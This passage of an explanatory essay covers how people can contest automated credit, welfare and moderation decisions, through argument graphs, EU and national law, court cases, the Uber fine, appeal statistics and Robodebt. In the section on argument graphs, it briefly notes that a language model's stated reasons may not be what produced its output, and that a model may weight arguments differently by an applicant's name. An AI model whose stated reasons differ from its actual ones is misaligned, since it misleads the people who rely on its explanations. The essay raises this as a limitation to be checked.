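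To check these conditions later, Lufthansa would need records of its prices and sales. If the algorithm learns from new data, the company would also need to keep the version that set the fare. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that such extensive records can conflict with data protection. They would not necessarily check every decision, because checking only the contested ones takes less work.

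Aler Tubella and colleagues use the 30% limit to illustrate what "comparable to previous years' prices" might mean, and that choice settles much of the dispute in advance. A passenger who considers a 29% rise abusive cannot argue this through the check, because the fare complies with the contract. They suggest that if the regulator has accepted the contract, compliance would be enough to dismiss a complaint. They expect their approach to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour.

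A loan policy might allow applicants one default in the past year. A compliance check would reliably catch a lender that refused someone because of a single default. The check would not help an applicant with two defaults who argues that her illness should excuse them, unless the policy already mentions illness. An argument graph can include her illness, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give it.

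*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the work on the compliance contract, adds a formal dialogue that ranks arguments instead of using numerical weights. The applicant and the institution's representative take turns. The following exchange combines some of the paper's examples. The representative says that the applicant is over 18, so she cannot apply for a youth loan. She replies that she can, because she is under 25 and unemployed. The representative answers that her identity card gives her age as 26. She now needs a stronger argument, such as proof that the system misread the card. Whoever can no longer produce a strong enough argument loses.

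A bare assertion ranks lowest in this dialogue, so the lender cannot win just by repeating that the refusal is correct. Arguments based directly on the data the system used rank highest. This disadvantages the applicant whose file contains a namesake's defaults, because the false entry gives the lender an argument of the strongest kind. Dignum and colleagues do allow challenges to incorrect data, but she would need evidence that outranks the file. They also note that an institution would have to list the kinds of arguments it accepts, and that people should be able to contest this list too.

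### False objections and arbitrary weights

A graph faithfully explains the final calculation, because anyone can repeat it. But it does not explain how a language model chose the arguments and their weights, so the doubts about whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output also apply here. The model might weight "stable job" at 0.3 for one applicant and 0.6 for another because of their names, and neither applicant could tell this from her graph. To find out, somebody would have to change the name and run the model again.

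DF-QuAD also treats a false objection the same as a true one. Suppose the defaults really are the applicant's, but she says they belong to a namesake. If the language model rates this claim as plausible and gives it a weight of 0.9, she gets the loan. Her statement may justify a review, but it doesn't justify reversing the refusal.

Conversely, a true objection can fail. Suppose another applicant makes the same objection with proof but has no stable job. The defaults argument again falls to 0.08, but there is no argument against refusal, so the remaining support raises "refuse" from 0.5 to 0.54. The lender refuses her for a reason she has almost completely disproved. If the lender deleted arguments that had been shown to be false, "refuse" would stay at 0.5 and she would get the loan.

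Repeating an argument can also change the result. In the original graph, a stable job with a weight of 0.3 does not outweigh defaults with a weight of 0.8. If the applicant restates the point four more times in different words, and each version gets 0.3, the combined attack is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

and "refuse" falls to 0.48. Someone has to notice that the five arguments make the same point.

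Even without mistakes or tricks, small differences in weight can decide a case. If the namesake objection has a weight of 0.60, "refuse" ends at 0.51 and the refusal stands. If it has a weight of 0.65, "refuse" ends at 0.49 and the lender grants the loan. It is hard to see how anyone could justify choosing one of these weights over the other. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and that people would probably disagree about them.

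An applicant who could set the weights would always win, and a lender who could set them after reading an objection could always defeat it. Publishing general weights in advance would at least prevent a lender from adjusting them against a particular person. When the credit file can settle a disputed fact, checking the file is better than arguing about the weight.

### Whether a machine may judge the challenge

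Diakopoulos argues that a challenge to an AI decision is a dispute over facts and norms, which AI systems cannot and should not settle themselves. In his account, the power to demand reasons and settle disputes belongs to courts, political bodies, the media and other forums outside the system. A lender's own program is particularly unsuited to this role because it may have no access to the facts that would prove the lender wrong. If its developers built it around the lender's credit policy, it is also badly placed to judge whether that policy is fair.

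People who prefer machine judges usually point to the faults of human ones. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, discusses an article by Zoe McCallum, who argues that an AI system has a complete understanding of the law and that its judgements do not vary with the time of day. Downes replies that people can sense countless differences between cases, even if they cannot name them or give them as an explanation. If so, human judges may be better at recognising an unusual case, but an applicant who appeals cannot dispute a consideration that the reviewer senses and cannot put into words.

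The best reply to Diakopoulos is to give the machine a smaller role. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests arguments and links each one to the text it came from. People can add arguments or change the strength of existing ones, and a separate program with fixed rules recalculates the conclusion. For example, the system might recommend a drug because it works against the patient's condition. If a doctor adds that this patient has a contraindication, the recommendation can change. The doctor decides how much the evidence matters for the patient, and the program calculates what follows from that judgement.

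In this design, the program recalculates the result but does not judge disputes. People still settle the norms, so Diakopoulos's point about them still holds. The reply also shows that a machine can do much of the remaining work, such as searching a long file for relevant evidence and applying an accepted correction consistently.

However, the doctor has an authority that a loan applicant lacks. If only the lender's staff can change the graph, they decide how much her objection counts. Diakopoulos cites work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who hold that staff can contest an output only if they have access to the reasons meant to justify it and the authority to act on those reasons. A reviewer who decides on the applicant's objection needs the same access and authority.

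Vasileiou and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested the separate parts of such systems, not long exchanges between people and machines. They ask whether checking and correcting the arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system, and whether people can easily find mistakes. People may also rely too heavily on arguments that look well organised, in which case a reviewer could appear to make her own judgement while approving the machine's.

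A program could reasonably be allowed to decide in the applicant's favour on simple factual errors. If an official identity number proves that the defaults belong to someone else, the program can delete them and recalculate the result within seconds, and the lender can still check the evidence before lending the money. But if the program rejects her objection, a person should review it, because the program may have misread her evidence.

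## The legal right to contest a decision

European data protection law gives some people the right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, separates this right from the right to information. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Under Article 22(3), they can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

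### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The regulation prohibits such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented.

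A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must offer at least the safeguards in Article 22(3). If it relies on a national law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Recital 71, in the preamble, also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals help courts interpret the articles and do not create rights on their own. Article 22 itself includes the right to contest a decision but does not mention an explanation, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

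The word "solely" excludes many people from Article 22. If a loan officer considers the model's recommendation and makes the decision, the article does not apply, even if the officer follows the score. This gives lenders a reason to put a person nominally in charge. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch data protection authority does not accept a rubber stamp as human intervention. But an applicant may find it hard to prove that the officer who signed her refusal never really looked at it.

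She has other rights no matter who made the decision. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so if her file lists a stranger's default, she can have the entry corrected. But correcting the file does not reverse the refusal, and without Article 22(3) she may have to apply again.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it unclear whether the lender or the agency has made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

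SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal which items it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

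The CJEU ruled that a credit agency's score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score. The agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain the agency's calculation.

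As a result, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU added that a national law authorising it must provide for human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to challenge the decision, and must include measures to correct inaccurate data. The ruling helps an applicant whose file wrongly lists a stranger's default, because the mistake is often in the agency's database and the agency can recalculate the score.

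The judgment did not give OQ a remedy. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so the case went back to Wiesbaden. The law firm Michalsons notes that the court there still had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. More than five years had passed since OQ complained to the commissioner in October 2018, and SCHUFA said it had already erased the score. The lender was not a party to the case, and the judgment did not address whether it would have to reconsider her application if her score improved.

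### An explanation meant to support a challenge

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns how much a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the operator had acted on.

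An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not given CK meaningful information, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again to have the ruling enforced.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that counted as equivalent. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

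The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

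The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not comply. If the score CK saw differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company has to explain the difference.

The CJEU also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that wants to do so must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access wherever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. This resembles having a confidential case worker inspect the model on an applicant's behalf, except that the inspector has public authority.

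According to the CJEU, the main purpose of this right to information is to let people express their view and contest the decision effectively. The court therefore treats an explanation as preparation for a challenge. CK was not yet contesting the decision. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, notes that the national court has to settle the dispute, which was about enforcing her right to an explanation. Neither court was deciding whether the operator should have given her the contract.

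### What the right to contest leaves open

Article 22(3) does not specify who should review a contested decision, how soon they must answer, what evidence is enough, or what must happen if the objection is correct. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) call the right "barely articulated" (quoted in Freiesleben and colleagues). Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) observe in *Two Means to an End Goal* that EU legislation provides for explanations and contestation but gives no guidelines for turning them into system requirements. Drawing on interviews with 14 experts, they distinguish judicial from non-judicial channels. An applicant who writes to the lender is using a non-judicial channel, while OQ and CK had to go to court even to get information.

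Kaminski and Urban classify ways of specifying such a right by two choices. Lawmakers can write precise rules or open standards, and they can regulate only the procedure or also give people substantive rights. For a loan, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The lender must answer a challenge within 30 days | The lender must answer within a reasonable time |
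| Substantive right | The lender must reverse a refusal that depended on another person's default | The lender must reverse an unreasonable refusal |

On its own, Article 22(3) is closest to an open standard for procedure. A precise substantive rule would work better for simple mistakes in the data, because both sides can check whether a default belongs to the applicant. Such a rule would be harder to write for an applicant whose illness caused her defaults, because the reviewer has to judge how much the illness should count.

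Freiesleben and colleagues argue that existing law may already entitle people to more than XAI researchers usually assume. In their reading, the right to express a point of view includes submitting facts that the model never received. They also argue that a right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps a person understand the decision. This could include what-if access and figures on predictive multiplicity, which would show that person how uncertain the decision was. They cite Recital 71 in support, under which organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

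The claim about new facts is strong, because a right to express a view would be worth little if the applicant could only repeat what was already on her file. The case for what-if access is weaker. The CJEU accepted that telling someone how changes in her data would affect the result might be a sufficient explanation. What-if access would, however, let the applicant choose which changes to examine instead of leaving that choice to the company.

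Multiplicity figures are the hardest to fit into the law. A lender that trained 100 models and used one "actually applied" only that one. The duty to minimise errors may give the lender a reason to compare the models before making decisions, but it does not necessarily require the lender to tell each applicant how the other 99 would have treated her. A court could accept that this evidence is useful and still conclude that the GDPR does not require the lender to disclose it.

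The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment partly addresses the concern that what-if access could expose trade secrets, since a court or regulator can examine secret material. It does not address the cost of the additional models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that each of these models would have to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability.

They reply that the right to contest may become meaningless without this evidence. That goes too far for an applicant who can prove that a default on her file belongs to someone else, since she can contest the refusal without multiplicity figures or repeated queries. The argument is more persuasive for applicants whose files are accurate and who have no other way to find out how uncertain the refusal was.

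Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that an XAI explanation alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. This is compatible with the CJEU's example. A counterfactual might satisfy the duty to explain under Article 15, but the lender would still have a separate duty to let the applicant contest the decision.

### An explanation without a right to challenge

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act makes the separation even clearer. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, whether or not a person is involved in the decision. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of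 the decision.

The right in Article 86 can help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score and whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. But it does not entitle her to contest the refusal or oblige anyone to reconsider it. A lender could comply by explaining that the score was decisive and that the two defaults on her record were the main reason for it. If one of the defaults is not hers, she has to use her right to have the data corrected and then persuade the lender to reconsider her application.

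The start date of this right is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a page by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that recent amendments left the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. However, the amendments, which the EU (2026) adopted in July, postponed some rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to systems on the list only from 2 December 2027.

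Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But those sections include the provision that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

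### Changes to who can appeal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions treat a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve decisions without reviewing them. They also remove most of the general prohibition on solely automated decisions, while keeping tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still give people information about a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

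Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, extended the right to appeal to important decisions in which an AI system was a substantial factor, even if a person also took part. Someone who received an unfavourable decision would get the principal reasons and a chance to correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review of the appeal if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, so the bill is better evidence of how to draft such a right than of how one works in practice.

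| Provision | Applies if a person makes the decision using AI | Gives reasons or other information | Gives a right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Generally no | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | No | Not in the article itself | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK law of 2025 | Only if the person's involvement is not meaningful | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado bill as passed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

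None of these provisions specifies what an applicant has to prove for a challenge to succeed.

The EU may also revise Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reported in August 2026 that this was still a proposal. The change of form might matter less than it seems, because the CJEU already interprets the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. For someone who has been refused, it matters more whether the safeguards in Article 22(3) remain.

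### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out of their accounts. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

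The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), the company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions.

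Both sides could be partly right, because a driver might be able to dispute a suspension that no person had approved. But a dispute procedure does not make an automated decision lawful under Article 22 unless one of the exceptions also applies. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the violations.

The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. The fine can deter Uber and other companies from automating such decisions, which protects drivers who might never bring a challenge. It does not restore anyone's account or replace lost earnings, and drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately.

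These drivers had help from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, which brought the complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 of them. But many people would not know they had anything to complain about. In a survey the Dutch authority published in 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

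## Who contests, what it achieves, and the case against relying on it

People who know they have a right to contest a decision may still doubt that doing so would change anything. An experiment about a fictional loan and interviews about a fictional fine suggest that many do. Figures on real appeals are more encouraging, at least for the few people who appeal.

### Whether an appeal makes a refusal seem fairer

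Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 online participants about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. They randomly varied whether Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the result, whether an employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence cases, and what kind of appeal Kim had. Some participants read that Kim could not appeal, some that Kim could send objections and new information to the same system, and others that Kim could ask a different person to decide again from the original information.

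Explanations made participants rate the bank's information as fairer, and both kinds of appeal made them rate its procedure as fairer. The employee's checks had no detectable effect. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27).

Much of the appeal's effect came from answers to one question, which was whether Kim could get the decision corrected. This is close to asking whether an appeal existed. Participants also rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, how much voice Kim had in the process and how much influence Kim had over the result.

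| | Voice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| New information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by a different person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal improved the ratings for voice, but every average stayed below zero. Participants apparently thought that Kim could object but not affect much.

Adding an explanation did not make an appeal seem fairer, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect. This does not contradict the view that people need explanations to contest decisions, because the participants were judging somebody else's imaginary refusal and none of them had to write an appeal. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether appeals correct mistakes, and an appeal that nobody reads might raise the ratings just as much as one that is read.

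### What people say they would need

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who rent out their homes to imagine contesting a decision. Each read a fictional letter from their city, which said that their home was an illegal holiday rental and warned of a fine of up to 21,750 euros. In the scenario, they had six weeks to object by phone, and the city had used an AI system based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

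An information sheet listed SHAP-style scores, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. Everyone wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but they could not learn this from the scores. One participant said "Don't give me these numbers" and asked what rule the owner had broken.

Participants who imagined that they had broken the rules said they would accept the warning if the city showed them evidence. Those who imagined having a licence could send it. The hardest case was an owner who had never rented to tourists, because it is difficult to prove that nobody stayed. This was the only case in which some participants wanted to challenge the system and not just its result.

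People who knew little about AI mostly had no use for information about how the system worked. Only those with experience in AI fairness thought they could use details of the model and its development in a challenge. The researchers recruited seven people each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI, so the general public would probably find such details even less useful.

Many participants wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes should not be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that the city talk to people before sending a warning, so it could discover some mistakes without anyone having to appeal.

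Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 regulation experts, who were more optimistic about explanations. The experts discussed a French welfare agency's fraud detection system and sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. They thought a good explanation helps people tell an unacceptable decision from one that is merely unwelcome, so people are less likely to appeal just to cause delay.

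The experts thought explanations and individual appeals were less useful when the problem is the policy behind a system. An agency that mainly investigates vulnerable people can explain each investigation accurately, hear every complaint, and still choose the same targets. Several experts preferred collective challenges in such cases but thought the EU had not explored them enough. One also feared that institutions that did all this properly would be overwhelmed with requests.

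### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best figures on real appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans available under the US public programme Medicare. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before they provide care. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of all refusals.

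KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has figures for 2025, but only for non-urgent appeals to the largest insurers. The lower reversal rate of 67% may therefore not mean that appeals have become less successful. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay.

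The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a right to challenge online platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million internal appeals. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that compiles the platforms' own reports, has more recent figures.

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
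|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | – | 67% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| EU platforms, first two years of the law | – | 30% |
| EU platforms, second half of 2025 | – | 39% |

Not all of these decisions are automated. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures do not separate refusals that involved AI from the rest. Platforms use both software and human moderators. The figures are therefore evidence about appeals in general and do not measure how often AI makes mistakes.

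People who appeal are not a random sample either. They may have stronger cases than others, or more time and better help. If people appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all refusals that a review would reverse is

$$a r + (1 - a)\,u$$

where *u* is the unknown share of unappealed refusals that would also have been reversed. For the nursing facilities, this comes to 0.17 + 0.82*u*. If nobody else had a good case, a review of every refusal would reverse 17% of them. If the others had equally good cases, it would reverse 95%. HHS OIG does not estimate *u*, but the high success rate makes it concerned about the patients who never appealed.

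A reversal also does not prove that the insurer misjudged the information it had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. In that case, the patient needed the care all along, and the appeal corrected an incomplete file.

European users who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body. The news site Gript reports that these bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions they reviewed. However, Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says that platforms often fail to send it the disputed content. It then rules for the user by default, which does not establish that the platform was wrong.

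### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little a chance to object can achieve. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not seem to match, it asked people to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they did not supply payslips or similar proof, the system often divided their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

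Suppose a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight. Recipients can earn 100 dollars without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been

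$$500 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 50$$

| Each fortnight without work | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 500 | 50 |
| Benefit paid | 500 | 500 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 450 |

The system calculates that she owes 5,850 dollars over 13 fortnights, when she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but unreliable for those who move in and out of work, who are especially likely to need benefits.

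Robodebt's calculation was simple enough to explain in a sentence and did not need machine learning. The woman could object, but she had to find old payslips to disprove a debt for which the government had no good evidence. If her employer had closed or she had thrown the payslips away, a perfect explanation of the averaging would not have helped her produce them.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in court but kept using the method. It conceded a test case in the Federal Court only in November 2019. By then it had claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

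### The burden on people who appeal

Appeals favour people who have time, money and confidence. Lyons and colleagues note that cost, time and a lack of legal knowledge can keep people from challenging decisions in court, which is particularly worrying when an algorithm mostly affects vulnerable communities.

Still, raising a doubt demands much less of a person than proving that the institution is wrong. The woman in the Robodebt example could have said that she was unemployed for half the year. The government could then have asked her former employer for the dates and amounts of her pay before claiming a debt. A case worker could also have helped her object.

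Institutions can remove other obstacles. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta must make it easier for European users to challenge its decisions. It must also put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to file a second appeal.

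These measures reduce the burden but do not remove it, since somebody still has to notice the mistake and make the first objection. That is a good reason for institutions to check their decisions before acting on them, but not for abolishing appeals, because without an appeal the woman with the false debt would have to pay it.

### Faults that remain after an appeal

Carney's rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. Individual appeals can even protect a bad method, because an institution can settle with those who complain and keep collecting from everyone else.

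The nursing facility figures show how this could pay. Out of 1,000 refusals, patients appeal 180 and win 171. The insurer has to review 180 cases and pay for most of that care, but 829 refusals stand. An insurer can therefore lose nearly every appeal and still have no financial reason to refuse fewer people, though this does not mean that any insurer plans it that way.

Appeals can still reveal faults if somebody outside the institution collects the results. HHS OIG compared insurers and found that one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all requests for nursing facility care. When patients appealed its refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews and regularly collect data on individual requests. The agency did not say whether it agreed.

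Some of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed similarly suggested that people wrongly flagged by a system could pool their cases, look for a pattern and challenge the system together. This would help with a fault like averaging, which produces the same mistake many times. It would help less when someone's file contains a stranger's default, because her neighbours' files may be correct.

### Whether reviewers can do the job

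A human reviewer might just agree with the machine. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who made decisions with AI recommendations. Explanations that listed important features influenced how fair people thought the recommendations were, and perceived fairness was related to how readily people followed the recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Giving a lender's reviewers SHAP scores may therefore make them more confident but no more accurate.

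People do not always defer to a score. A more favourable one did not noticeably sway the American admissions officers described earlier. A reviewer on appeal also has the applicant's own account of what went wrong, which the original decision maker may have lacked.

An institution can test its reviewers by mixing in old cases whose correct outcome it knows, such as 50 wrong refusals and 50 correct ones.

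| | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Overall reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Second reviewer | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |

The first reviewer reverses more decisions but cannot tell a wrong refusal from a correct one. A high reversal rate is therefore not enough to show that reviews work, and the published figures on insurers and platforms cannot show whether they do.

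Outside scrutiny may make reviewers more careful. Medicare Advantage automatically sends rejected appeals to an independent reviewer, while two other kinds of American health insurance, Medicaid managed care and the plans sold on federal marketplaces, do not. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace plans. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested automatic review may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. But these programmes differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

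Reviews also cost money. If patients had appealed every Medicare Advantage refusal in 2024, insurers would have had nearly nine times as many appeals to decide. Platforms ruled on 45.3 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Independent review on that scale can reach only a tiny share of complaints.

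How institutions pay for reviews may matter as much as the total cost. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, explain that the EU's eleven dispute bodies are currently free for users, and that the platform pays the fees whichever side wins. They argue that these fees reward the bodies for handling many cases rather than for handling them well, and call for research before the flaw becomes fatal.

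Charging a platform more when it loses would give it a reason to make fewer mistakes, which would also reduce the number of appeals. The extra money should not go to the dispute body, which would otherwise profit from ruling against the platform. Even so, a company with millions of small disputes cannot give each one the attention a court gives a case, so it makes sense to reserve human reviewers for decisions that seriously affect someone's life.

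### Holding people and machines to the same standard

Some philosophers object that critics demand more of algorithms than of people. Huang and Grote attribute versions of this argument to Taylor and to Karlan and Kugelberg, who hold that a right to an explanation would require more transparency than we expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. A loan officer cannot fully explain what happened in her brain, and we do not usually ask her to.

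The double-standard objection is strong against demands for a full account of a model's inner workings, but much weaker against a right to contest. People could appeal against human decisions long before AI. If a loan applicant's file wrongly includes a stranger's default, she needs the lender to correct it whether a person or a model refused her. If the law lets her contest only the model's decision, lawmakers can remove the double standard by letting her contest the loan officer's decision as well.

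The potential scale of a model's errors is also a reason to check it more thoroughly than a single employee. Robodebt wrongly averaged people's incomes hundreds of thousands of times, while a clerk making the same mistake would have affected only the files she handled.

### Testing instead of appeals

Without individual explanations, people need some other protection. The main alternative is for independent experts to test models and certify the good ones. In Huang and Grote's account, Grote and Paulo argue that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. People could instead rely on institutions that make sure competent experts have done the work, much as they do with science. The interviews about holiday rentals partly support this view, since most participants doubted that they could use technical information about the model.

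Testing would have been far better than appeals at stopping Robodebt. An independent examiner could have taken a few hundred people with known fortnightly earnings, compared their true debts with those calculated from averaged income, and found the fault before the government sent any letters or anyone had to look for old payslips. Testing also protects people who do not know that a model has harmed them, and it can reveal unequal treatment that cannot be seen in any single case.

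A model can pass every test and still receive false information. Suppose a certified lender handles a million applications a year, and one file in 1,000 contains somebody else's default. An examiner who checks a random sample of 3,000 files will find about three such mistakes. This is enough to estimate how common they are, but it leaves about 997 affected people unidentified. Many of them could recognise the mistake immediately if the lender showed them their files.

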